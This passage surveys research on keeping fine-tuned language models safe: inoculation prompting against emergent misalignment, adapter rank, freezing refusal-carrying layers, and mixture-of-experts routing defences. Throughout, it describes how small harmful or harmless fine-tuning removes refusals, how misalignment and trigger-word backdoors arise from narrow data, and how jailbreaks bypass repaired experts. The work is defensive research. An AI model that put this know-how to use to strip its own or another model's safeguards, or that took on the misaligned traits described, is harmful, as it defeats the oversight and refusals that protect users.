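Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, apply a similar idea by adding a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait during training and leaving it out when the model is in use. In a simple test, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers written in capitalised Spanish. When they included an instruction to speak Spanish during training, the model later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time, compared with 2% when it was trained without the instruction.

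Training changes a model most where the model gives the training data a low probability. If it gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01, the loss is −ln 0.01, or about 4.6. If the system prompt has already raised that probability to 0.9, the loss is only about 0.1, and training has little left to correct.

Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." to counter emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers in GPT-4.1 after training on insecure code, on answers that gamed the scoring of low-stakes tasks, or on unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Without the prompt, even the last dataset, which contained nothing harmful, made the model misaligned. The model still learned the narrow behaviour in each dataset.

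Drake and Eberstadt tested inoculation on the rank-32 adapter by describing the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise requested by the user. Misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 0.0% in the chat model and from 4.3% to 1.0% in the base model. Coherent code answers rose from 65% to 87% of the total, but the share of code that was insecure fell from about 28% to 10%. The drop in insecure code is welcome here, but inoculation might also weaken a narrow skill that a developer wanted the model to learn.

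Their other method, persona-orthogonal training, erases the persona direction from the later layers' activations at every training step, but not after training. Arditi and colleagues erased the refusal direction in a similar way. The method reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while erasing a random direction reduced them only to 4.4%. The model still wrote nearly as much insecure code as the control (8.0% against 10.4%). This was a single training run, but an earlier technique of the same kind had cut misalignment from training on insecure code about tenfold in the coding version of Qwen.

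Drake and Eberstadt warn against using this method with data such as the medical advice, because pushing away from the persona made matters worse there. But pushing away subtracts a fixed amount, so training can lower the loss by changing the weights to counteract it. Erasing the direction instead removes whatever the weights contribute along it in those layers. Drake and Eberstadt report persona-orthogonal training only for insecure code, so its effect with medical advice is unknown.

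Inoculation also has limits. Tan and colleagues could still draw misaligned answers from inoculated models with some system prompts about writing code, so the trait had become conditional on context rather than disappearing. A prompt that described the model as a coding assistant without mentioning the flaws did not help. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a paper by another team, trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training kept nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity, but in some other combinations a strong request for a trait pushed that trait below its starting level.

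The harder requirement for a model that learns continuously is that someone must know which trait to name before training. Tan and colleagues' general prompt makes this easier, because it worked for three unrelated datasets. But it was much less effective when they hid the insecure code behind a trigger word and mixed it with secure code. They then had to mention in the prompt that the bad behaviour depended on an unusual word, though they did not need to know the word.

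### Rank as a safety setting

These experiments show that a narrower update is not always safer. On Qwen2.5-32B, the adapter with the fewest parameters changed the model's behaviour on the widest range of questions. This seems to be partly because the adapter was restricted to one direction, which left the model too little room to learn the specific task, so it strengthened a general trait instead. A low rank can therefore make changes in behaviour less local when it is hard to learn only the specific task from the data.

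Higher rank is not reliably safer either. Full fine-tuning spread misalignment from medical advice to a fifth of all answers, and *SPQR* found that higher ranks lost more safety even with harmless data. No rank is safe for every model and dataset, so a developer would have to test the combination in use. This matters commercially because a provider that trains separate models for many customers is likely to use low-rank adapters, the cheap way to fine-tune a large model.

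Tests that cover only the subject of the new data could miss much of the damage. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) used adapters to train models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each on bad answers from one of 12 combinations of subject (medicine, finance or sport) and task (advising, tutoring, criticising or summarising). Misalignment spread more readily to another subject with the same task than to another task in the same subject. After learning from bad medical tutoring, for example, a model may be more likely to misbehave when it tutors someone in finance than when it summarises a medical article.

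Drake and Eberstadt tested only adapters and full fine-tuning, and other forms of confinement restrict learning differently. A sparse update to a memory table may change 10,000 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or about ten million numbers, so it can store far more specific material than a rank-1 adapter. If Drake and Eberstadt's account is right, such an update would rely less on a persona to fit its data. Training the same model on insecure code through a memory table and then asking it the eight questions would test this directly.

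## Freezing the layers that carry refusal

An adapter can remove refusals even when every core weight is frozen. In a stricter form of confinement, the developer finds the weights or layers that matter most for refusing harmful requests, freezes them, and trains only the rest. In most tests, this preserved many refusals when the new data were harmless or contained only a few harmful examples. It failed with a hundred harmful examples, because changing the remaining layers was enough to make the model comply.

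### Freezing scattered weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2 chat models that serve refusals and little else. They scored each weight w by

score = |w × gradient of L with respect to w|

which estimates how much the error L would change if w were zero. They computed the scores once on refusals of harmful requests and once on ordinary instructions, then kept the weights that ranked high only for refusals. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights this way pushed attack success close to 100%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. When they removed the top refusal weights without sparing those that ordinary instructions also need, accuracy fell to about 35%.

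If so few weights carry refusals, freezing them should protect refusals during later training. Wei and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary instructions while freezing the weights with the highest refusal scores. The table shows attack success after this training.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
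| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing helped noticeably only when the model was fine-tuned on ten examples. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the old refusal mechanism, though they did not trace any. The test was severe, since fine-tuning on ten harmless examples was enough to make an unprotected model answer half of the harmful requests.

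### Freezing a band of middle layers

Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, froze whole layers instead. They ran pairs of prompts through four chat models and compared the activations at the last token, layer by layer. In the early layers, the activations for a harmful and a harmless prompt are as similar as those for two harmless prompts. From some middle layer onwards, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts diverge, and the gap widens before it levels off. The layers where it widens are the first estimate of the band that carries refusal.

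To find the edges, Li and colleagues multiplied all the weights in a candidate band of layers by a number slightly above 1 and counted refusals on 721 harmless questions with dangerous-sounding verbs. Llama-2-7B-Chat normally refused 169 of them. It refused 268 with layers 7 to 14 amplified, 297 with layers 6 to 14, and 189 with layers 5 to 14, so they set the lower edge at layer 6. The resulting bands cover five to nine layers, depending on the model.

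Their method, safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), trains every layer outside the band. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B answered 5.8% of 520 harmful requests. After full fine-tuning on ordinary instructions it answered 44.4%, but with the band frozen it answered 9.6%. Freezing an equal proportion of the scattered weights that Wei's method selects left the rate at 43.7%.

Li and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into 1,000 ordinary ones. With 50 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 26.0% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning and 7.9% with the band frozen. With 200, freezing the band lowered the rate from 93.5% to 68.3%, so the model still answered most harmful requests. Phi-3-mini, a smaller model, answered 78.8% after training with 200 harmful examples and its band frozen.

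### Finding the depth at which refusal returns

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested freezing against training data that contained only harmful requests with compliant answers. The tests used six chat models from four families, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model received a rank-16 adapter on its attention layers, trained on 5 to 100 examples, with three random seeds per setting.

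To locate the damage, they ran the released model and the damaged model side by side on the same tokens. At one layer, they replaced the damaged model's activations with the released model's, while the damaged model read the prompt and as it wrote each new token. The layers above kept their damaged weights. If the damaged model then refuses, its upper layers can still produce a refusal when they receive the right input.

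Refusals returned abruptly as the replacement moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal rate jumped from at most 5% when activations were replaced at layer 12 to 77–91% when they were replaced at layer 15. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the earliest layer at which refusals recover to at least half of the highest rate that replacement can achieve.

They then repeated the attack with every layer up to the measured depth frozen, so that no adapter could train there. On Llama-3.1-8B, they froze layers 0 to 17, or 18 of the 32 layers. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the end of the network. They also ran the test with full fine-tuning instead of adapters, and tested the exact layer bands that Li and colleagues had published.

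### Refusals after a hundred harmful examples

Lee and colleagues counted a fluent reply as a refusal if it contained any of a list of stock phrases, and separately used Llama Guard to judge whether each reply was unsafe. The table gives the results on 100 harmful requests after training on 100 harmful examples. Ranges cover the three seeds.

| Model | Frozen layers | Refusals before training | Refusals after, layers frozen | Unsafe after, nothing frozen | Unsafe after, layers frozen |
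|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Adapters** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |
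| **Full fine-tuning** | | | | | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 96–98% | 67–85% |
| **Full fine-tuning, SPPFT bands** | | | | | |
| Llama-3-8B | 6–12 of 32 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 92–99% | 90–99% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–10% | 63–97% | 81–90% |
| Gemma-2B | 6–11 of 18 | 93–97% | 12–19% | 85–95% | 66–80% |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 of 32 | 99–100% | 1–5% | 86–96% | 78–97% |

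Freezing did not preserve refusals in any of these tests. Freezing the published SPPFT bands of layers worked about as well as freezing equally wide bands elsewhere in the network. Lee and colleagues describe the original SPPFT evaluation as limited to backdoor and ordinary data, but it also included a mixed-data test. In both studies, the protection weakened as harmful examples increased.

In the adapter tests, freezing the lower layers made replies less harmful, while freezing the upper layers as a control barely did. With the lower layers frozen, 30% of replies were safe despite containing no stock refusal, up from 7%. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, Llama restated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". Counting refusal phrases therefore overstates the damage, although most of Llama's replies were still unsafe.

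Freezing worked much better when there were fewer harmful training examples. With five, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91–96% of harmful requests with its lower layers frozen, 16–24% with the control and 0–5% with nothing frozen. The protection still held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. OLMo-2-7B kept 95–98% of its refusals at 25 examples, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some of theirs.

A customer's data are more likely to include a few harmful examples by accident than to be entirely harmful. When 5 of 100 training examples were harmful, the frozen Llama model refused 74–92% of requests and learned the ordinary task almost as well as the unfrozen model. With 15 harmful examples, it refused only 8–14%.

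### How damage arises in the free layers

Suppose a frozen layer turns its input h into a score s = 2h − 3, where training cannot change the 2 or the −3. The layers above pass s on unchanged, and the model refuses when the final score is positive. A harmful request gives h = 2, so s = 1 and the model refuses. If training changes the layers below so that the same request gives h = 1.4, the frozen layer computes −0.2 and the model complies. If training instead makes the layers above subtract 1.5, the frozen layer still computes 1, but the final score is −0.5 and the model complies.

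Freezing from the bottom up rules out the first kind of damage, because the frozen layers receive the same input as before and compute exactly the same output. Any damage must then come from the layers above. When Lee and colleagues repeated the replacement test on Llama with layers 0 to 17 frozen, the transition depth moved from layer 15 to layers 27 and 28. With only layers 0 to 5 frozen, it stayed at layer 15, which could still be trained. On the other five models, the transition moved to a depth two to nine layers above the frozen boundary.

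The upper layers had also changed in the original attack, but those changes were too weak to stop refusals once the lower layers' output was restored. As the frozen region grew, the total size of the update fell to 0.55 times the original, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times the original.

Frozen layers can go wrong when earlier layers change their inputs. The most direct evidence comes from training only the bottom four layers and freezing every later one. Refusals fell to 0–32% across the six models, and 50–95% of replies were unsafe. Training only the top four layers also removed most refusals on five models, but at most 28% of replies were unsafe on Tulu, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen. OLMo-2-13B still refused 57–69% of requests.

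These tests used one harmful dataset and one type of training, and only Llama was tested with the full series of frozen boundaries. They show that freezing the measured depth is not enough in these models, but another choice of frozen layers might still work.

### Better results on harmless data

Freezing individual weights can fail because refusals often depend on combinations of them. Suppose one output of a layer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights (3, 1). Harmful requests produce the input (1, 1), so the output is 4. A new task produces the input (1, −1), for which the output is 2 but should be 0. If the developer freezes w₁ at 3, training must raise w₂ to 3, which changes the output on harmful requests from 4 to 6.

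The developer could instead describe the weights by their sum, 4, which determines the output on harmful requests, and their difference, 2, which determines the output on the task. Freezing the sum and training the difference to 0 gives the weights (2, 2), which solve the task and still give 4 on harmful requests.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole matrices. They record the inputs to each layer while the model processes harmful requests and refusals, find the main directions of those inputs, and rewrite the weights as

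new W = WU

where the columns of U are those directions. They then freeze the 10% of entries in the rewritten matrix that most affect the refusals, and train the rest.

After training on school maths, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of 20.8%, averaged over plain requests and three jailbreak methods. Freezing the most important original weights lowered it to 9.2%, and the version with changed coordinates lowered it to 6.9%. Maths accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the benefit on this model therefore came from freezing, and the change of coordinates added a modest gain. U stays fixed throughout training, so it may describe harmful requests less well once earlier layers have changed.

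Kim and colleagues also tested SN-Tune, an existing method that freezes neurons identified as critical to safety. On Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time with SN-Tune and 3.6% with ordinary full fine-tuning. Freezing poorly chosen neurons, or using poor settings, can therefore leave a model more vulnerable to attack than freezing none.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, score each weight by its effect on a judge model's estimate of whether the reply is safe, multiplied by the typical spread of the weights. Adding noise to the highest-scoring 1% of weights raised attack success on Llama-3-8B from 15.3% to 59.1%, while adding noise to a random 1% left it at 15.6%. The critical weights lie mostly in the middle layers of ordinary models and in the later experts of mixture-of-experts models.

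To adapt a model, they train only the 10% of weights with the lowest scores. After Llama-3-8B learned to classify news this way, attack success was 15.8%, compared with 15.0% before training and 25.4% when they trained a random 10% instead. Accuracy on the task was about the same with either choice of weights. Freezing 90% of the weights therefore gave little protection when those weights were chosen at random.

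The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. Only the two rates within a row are comparable.

| Study | Frozen | Training data | Model | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 67% of weights | 100 ordinary instructions | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 94% | 89% |
| Li and colleagues | Layers 6–12 | Thousands of ordinary instructions | Llama-3-8B | 44% | 10% |
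| Kim and colleagues | 10% of rewritten weights | School maths | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 21% | 7% |
| Qi, Wu and colleagues | 90% of weights | News topics | Llama-3-8B | 25% (random 10% trained) | 16% |
| Lee and colleagues | Layers 0–17 | 95 ordinary, 5 harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | 78–94% | 8–16% |
| Li and colleagues | Layers 6–14 | 1,000 ordinary, 200 harmful | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 94% | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | Layers 0–17 | 100 harmful | Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% |

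Both 2026 studies that report gains use only harmless data in their main experiments, so they do not contradict the finding that freezing fails with a hundred harmful examples. Freezing the right weights prevents much of the damage that harmless training does to refusal, but harmful training directly teaches the model to comply, so any trainable layer that can produce compliance will change in that direction.

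### Freezing the whole core

Designs that train only a new module freeze every core weight, which is more than any of these defences freeze. The module's output still enters the model's activations, so every frozen layer above it receives altered inputs. Lin's memory layer is at layer 12 of 22, with ten layers above it. The N-gram table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next feeds in at the second of 48 layers, so nearly all of the network's layers are above it.

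The bottom-four-layers test is the closest comparison for such an early module, and training those layers did more harm than training the top ones. The comparison is loose because an adapter acts on every token, while a memory table changes the result only where the model looks up a changed row. No one has yet compared the effects of the same harmful data in modules at different depths.

Cutting the harmful part out of a module afterwards is also unreliable. Lee and colleagues split adapter updates into directions and removed the two strongest from each matrix. This restored refusals to 76–100% on four models when the adapters had been trained briefly on the attention layers. On Llama, refusals recovered to only 34% with a wider adapter trained for eight passes, and stayed at zero after an attack designed to spread the update evenly over many directions.

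Confinement does guarantee that the layers below the lowest trained module compute exactly what they did before on the same text, so a developer could use them to detect harmful requests even if the model no longer refuses them. Activations in these layers cannot shift in the way that Lee and colleagues observed in damaged models. They trained a simple classifier on the released models' activations and applied it unchanged to those of the damaged models. It still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones most of the time, but the scores had shifted so far that its original cut-off was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests.

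Such a detector may not need many layers. Classifiers applied about 30% of the way up the network separated the two kinds of prompt almost as well in three base models as in their chat versions, which suggests that much of the ability to recognise harm comes from pretraining. A memory layer halfway up would leave enough untouched layers for the detector, but a table at the second layer would leave almost none. The developer would still have to block the flagged requests or send them to the released model, and the detector would miss harmful answers that a misaligned model gives to harmless questions.

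## Safety-relevant experts in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model runs only a few of its experts on each token, so a developer can confine new learning to one expert and freeze the rest. The model's refusals then depend on which experts the router picks as well as on what the frozen weights contain. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran about two-thirds of the usual number of experts on each token without changing any weights. When a prompt told the models not to refuse, three of the nine tested answered harmful requests significantly more often.

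### How a router picks experts

For each token, with activations x, the layer computes

scores = W_r x

p = softmax of the scores

output = sum of wᵢ × fᵢ(x) over the k experts with the highest scores

W_r has one row for each expert, and fᵢ is expert i, a small feed-forward network. A memory slot can be seen as a very small expert that returns the same value for every input. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of the 48 layers has 128 experts and runs 8 of them per token.

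Suppose a layer has four experts, p is (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and k is 2. The layer runs the first two experts. Some models use 0.5 and 0.3 as the weights w, while others rescale them to add up to 1, which gives 0.625 and 0.375. Many recent models also have shared experts, which run on every token whatever the router picks.

A newly added expert needs its own row of W_r, which the developer trains along with the expert. The developer can instead train only a chosen existing expert.

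### Experts trained apart and joined later

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) built a model for organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals and banks. The team, led by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), first trained a 7-billion-parameter public model on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner then copies the public model's feed-forward layers and trains the copy as a new expert alongside the originals. The owner trains only this expert and its router row, on 50 billion tokens in this experiment, while the original feed-forward layers and the attention layers stay frozen.

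The router row starts as an average of embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text's meaning) of the owner's documents, so text resembling those documents scores highly. To merge the experts, the developer stacks the rows from all the owners into one W_r. During training, each new expert competed only with the public one, but after merging it competes with all the others too. Shi and colleagues therefore give each new expert a negative bias b, so that it beats the public expert only if

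r_new · x + b > r_public · x

If the new expert's row gives 2.0, the bias is −0.5 and the public row gives 1.7, the new expert scores 1.5 and loses.

The final model has eight experts and runs four per token. The table compares it with the public model and with ordinary models trained further on a single owner's data.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Code | News writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
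| Public model | 55.9 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 76.0 | 42.4 |
| Continued on maths only | 50.6 | 53.1 | 15.8 | 42.6 | 41.8 |
| Continued on code only | 29.5 | 6.0 | 21.0 | 45.1 | 30.7 |
| Continued on news only | 36.4 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 77.7 | 32.5 |
| FlexOlmo, all eight experts | 60.4 | 48.5 | 17.2 | 80.7 | 52.4 |

Unlike FlexOlmo, the models that continued training on one subject forgot much of the rest. Shi and colleagues report an average gain of 41% over the public model for FlexOlmo, although the averages in the table imply 24%. In a four-expert version, training the experts without the frozen public expert lowered the average score from 46.7 to 38.8.

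A user can remove an expert by deleting it and its row in the router. Without the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well on unrelated tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest that a developer might include an expert trained on toxic text for research on detecting toxicity and leave it out of a public product. They did not test refusals, and the model had only been pretrained, so it had no trained refusals to lose.

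### How a new expert can change an old answer

Suppose the layers above make the model decline a request when one number in this layer's output is greater than 4. Expert A outputs 6 for that number and expert B outputs 2. On a request for a dangerous chemical, the router gives them weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the total is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4 and the model declines.

The developer now adds expert N, which was trained on chemistry manuals and contributes 0. If N outscores A, the layer runs N and B with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The total is then 0.8, and the model complies even though expert A is intact, because A did not run.

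If N instead runs on every token, as a shared expert does, A and B still run with their old weights, and the layer outputs 4.4 plus N's contribution. If N contributes −1, the total is 3.4 and the model complies.

In a model that does not rescale the selected experts' weights, N can change the output even when it does not run, because softmax divides a total of 1 among all the experts. Suppose A and B have p values of 0.5 and 0.3 without N. If N gets a p value of 0.2 and ranks third, the weights of A and B fall to 0.4 and 0.24, so their combined output shrinks by a fifth.

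Any of these changes also alters the input to later layers, whose frozen routers may then pick different old experts. In a model that rescales, the developer can check for all these effects by logging which experts run on a harmful request and its old refusal. If N never appears in the log, every score is the same as before.

The best evidence that added output can change refusals comes from *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026), a defence that attached adapters to the shared experts of four models and trained them on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. The adapters held 0.06–0.25% as many parameters as the model, and the router and all the other experts stayed frozen. Attack success fell by up to 60%, while the average over five ability tests fell by at most 1.4%. Meng and colleagues chose shared experts because no change in routing can bypass them. For the same reason, a shared expert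 is a poor place for a narrow update, since new learning there affects every token, including those of a harmful request.

### Do refusals depend on routing?

On one account, the router sends harmful requests to particular experts that produce refusals, and the model stops refusing if the routing shifts. *SAFEx* (2025) found that switching off 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, out of more than 6,000, lowered its refusal rate by 22%.

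Running fewer experts is a milder change, since it drops the lowest-scoring ones regardless of what they do. In the Potraghloo experiment, attack success rose by 6.6 points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 9.5 on OLMoE and 18.4 on Qwen1.5-MoE, while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. When people rather than a judge model labelled the replies, the rise on Qwen1.5-MoE was 13.6 points. Two other models became safer. The three models that became less safe all use p directly as weights, so dropping experts also shrinks the layer's output. This shrinkage cannot be the whole cause, because two other models that use p this way showed no significant rise in attack success.

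Most of the harm arose while the model was reading the prompt and writing its first few tokens. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts for the prompt and the first eight output tokens, and fewer after that, attack success changed by between −2.1 and +1.3 points. A developer who adds an expert should therefore check most carefully how the model routes the prompt and those first tokens.

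On the other account, the router sorts tokens mainly by topic, and the experts that handle a topic also produce the refusals. A harmful question about chemistry and a harmless one would go to mostly the same experts, which would produce a refusal only for the harmful one. *RASET* (2026), a red-teaming study, reports that a model's safety behaviour can change with little change in routing.

The two accounts require different monitoring. If refusals depend on routing, a developer can monitor which experts receive harmful requests. If refusals come from within the topic experts, training could remove them while the routing still looked normal. A new expert is a risk either way. If routing follows topic, an expert trained on chemistry will receive harmful chemistry requests along with harmless ones, and it will not have learned to refuse them unless its training data included refusals.

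### Tracking drift on harmful requests

Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured how far fine-tuning shifts the routing of harmful requests. They define safety routing drift as the KL divergence between the released model's routing probabilities p and the fine-tuned model's probabilities q:

drift = sum over experts of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

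The drift is computed at the last token of each harmful request. If the released model gives three experts routing probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the fine-tuned model gives them (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), the drift is 0.39 − 0.14 − 0.07 = 0.18.

They fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 5,500 harmless instructions, or on 5,000 conversation summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples. In both cases, drift grew throughout training and correlated strongly with the share of unsafe replies. The correlation alone is weak evidence that drift causes unsafe replies, because anything that grows during training would correlate with the loss of refusals.

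A stronger test is to keep the routing from drifting. After each pass through the customer's data, Kim, Song and colleagues trained the model to reduce the drift on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies after training on the summaries with harmful examples.

| Model | Released | Plain fine-tuning | Safe examples mixed in | Drift penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 | 62 | 46 | 5 |
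| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 | 49 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 | 70 | 25 | 1 |

Summarisation scores stayed within about a point of plain fine-tuning, and training took 2% longer. Protection was weaker when OLMoE learned to write database queries, with 17% of its replies unsafe. On five larger models trained on 500 purely harmful examples, the penalty cut the share of unsafe replies from 67–84% to 2–8%. This is far better than freezing the lower layers achieved with a hundred harmful examples, but the penalty, unlike freezing, needs a list of harmful requests.

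The result does not prove that refusals depend only on which experts run. The router computes its scores from the activations, so a penalty that keeps the scores the same also limits how far the activations can move. The penalty may therefore preserve the model's recognition of a harmful request as well as its choice of experts. The timing of the tests also favours the method, because with three passes through the data, the last correction falls on the final training step and the tests measured a model that had just been corrected. A model that learns continuously would also serve people between corrections.

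Routing drift cannot explain every loss of refusals, because dense models, which have no experts, lose them too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) uses "routing" in a different sense and tests only dense models. Two versions of Llama 3 answered no harmful requests before full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and answered 59.6% and 85.7% of them afterward.

### Repairing experts while holding the routing still

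Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set out to make models refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests reworded to get past refusals. They pair a plain request that the model refuses with a reworded version that it answers. For each expert they compute

Δ = share of reworded requests that use it − share of plain requests that use it

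An expert that runs on 60% of the reworded requests and 25% of the plain ones has Δ = 0.35. Experts with Δ above a threshold are called safety-critical. Kim, Song and colleagues use the same term for experts that help the model refuse, while Liang and colleagues use it for experts that successful jailbreaks rely on.

Training alternates between two steps. It first teaches the safety-critical experts to refuse the reworded requests, with the router and all other experts frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to minimise

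L_router = average over layers of KL(P_plain ‖ P_reworded)

where each P is the routing distribution averaged over a batch. The aim is for a reworded request to take the same route as its plain version. Because the loss compares averages, it can miss large differences between single requests. If every plain request splits evenly between two experts, and half of the reworded ones go entirely to each expert, the averages match and the loss is zero.

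On OLMoE, the share of harmless replies to three kinds of jailbreak rose from 10–47% to 98–100%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it rose from 4–9% to 100%. These results required training on all three kinds. When Qwen3 was trained on only one, its share of harmless replies to the other two stayed below 20% in five of six cases. Ability scores hardly changed, but Qwen3 wrongly refused 24% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 5%. Training all the weights raised the rate of such refusals to 50–97%.

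Liang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary safety training works by changing the routing. They trained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse, then made the model process each prompt with the experts it had chosen before the training. The share of harmless replies fell from 99–100% to 54–61%, which means that much of the new safety depended on rerouting. With their own method, the share fell only to 94–96%, but that method had hardly changed the routing, so restoring the original routing could not have had much effect.

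A second test gives more direct evidence of where refusals are located. Restoring the repaired experts' old weights cut the share of harmless replies from 100% to 31%, while restoring the same number of randomly chosen experts left it at 92%. Copying the repaired experts into the original model raised the share from 10% to 74%, so copying experts can transfer refusals to another model without the new router.

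The repaired set is larger than "safety-critical" suggests, with 234 to 265 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts. All are in the bottom six of 16 layers, where they make up about two-thirds of the experts. Liang and colleagues describe the set as 10–15% of the experts in each layer, which does not fit these counts. The average Δ was about as large in the upper layers, but the selection rule favoured the early layers because their routing varied more between batches. In the same model, Kim, Song and colleagues found the most drift in the upper layers, and applying their penalty to the upper half alone worked about as well as applying it to every layer. One possible explanation is that changes in the lower layers alter the activations that the upper routers receive.

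An attack designed to bypass the repaired experts succeeded 12% of the time against this method, compared with 60% after training all the weights, but this was tested with only one attack on one model. About half of the jailbreaks that adapted over several turns of conversation still worked, even against a version of the method built for conversations.

### Safety scores as experts accumulate

Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) come closest to a continual-learning test in *Train Separately, Merge Together*. They extended the FlexOlmo approach to a 7-billion-parameter chat model and added four experts in turn. The safety score averages five sets of tests, and higher scores are safer.

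| Experts in the model | Safety | Chat | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 51.3 | 48.9 | 23.6 | 11.8 |
| + maths | 69.5 | 43.4 | 57.9 | 20.2 |
| + code | 72.4 | 38.5 | 58.5 | 48.1 |
| + tool use | 74.9 | 40.6 | 56.5 | 48.3 |
| + safety | 94.0 | 38.7 | 56.2 | 49.9 |

Safety rose even before Morrison and colleagues added the safety expert, probably because they mixed general instruction data into each expert's training. When they trained the maths expert on maths instructions alone, the safety score fell from 51.3 to 43.2 and the chat score from 48.9 to 15.7, even though the original expert was frozen. Code instructions alone raised the safety score to 65.4, and tool-use instructions alone raised it to 73.2. A new expert can therefore raise or lower safety, depending on its training data.

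The learning was not strictly confined to the new expert, because training only that expert did not work. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 on tool use with the input and output layers frozen, compared with 46.4 when those layers could train. During reinforcement learning, Morrison and colleagues also unfroze the attention layers. They averaged the different versions of the shared layers when they merged the experts, so deleting an expert would not exactly restore the released model.

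In a model with a safety expert, replacing the maths or code expert with a better one did little harm to the safety score, which rose from 92.9 to 94.0 with the new maths expert and fell from 94.3 to 94.0 with the new code expert. Each time, though, Morrison and colleagues retrained the router on a small sample of data from every subject, including safety, which is a form of replay. The final model also ran all five experts on every token, so the router only set their weights and no expert could displace another. Continuing to train the original model on all the new data gave a safety score of 93.1, less than a point below the model with separate experts.

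The test covers four additions in one order, with safety last. It does not track routing on harmful requests. Kim, Song and colleagues do, but they fine-tuned each model once and added no experts. No published study appears to add experts one after another to a finished chat model, with everything else frozen and no safety data for the router, while recording both refusals and which experts receive harmful requests. Such a study would show whether new experts draw harmful requests away from the old ones. Running it with and without refusals in each new expert's data would show how much protection depends on that data.

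## Whether key-value memory can store dispositions as well as facts

A new expert is a whole sub-network, so it can learn skills and habits as well as facts. A memory slot only returns a stored value, and tests of memory layers have mostly measured how well they learn facts. Research on editing facts in ordinary models gives reason to doubt that slots can hold only facts, so confining new learning to a memory table may not protect a model's values. A stored value can push a reply in any direction, so what a slot can do depends largely on how often the model reads it.

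### Ordinary layers as memories

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed that ordinary feed-forward layers already work much like a memory layer. They wrote the layer's output as

output = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + mₙvₙ, where mᵢ = ReLU(x · kᵢ)

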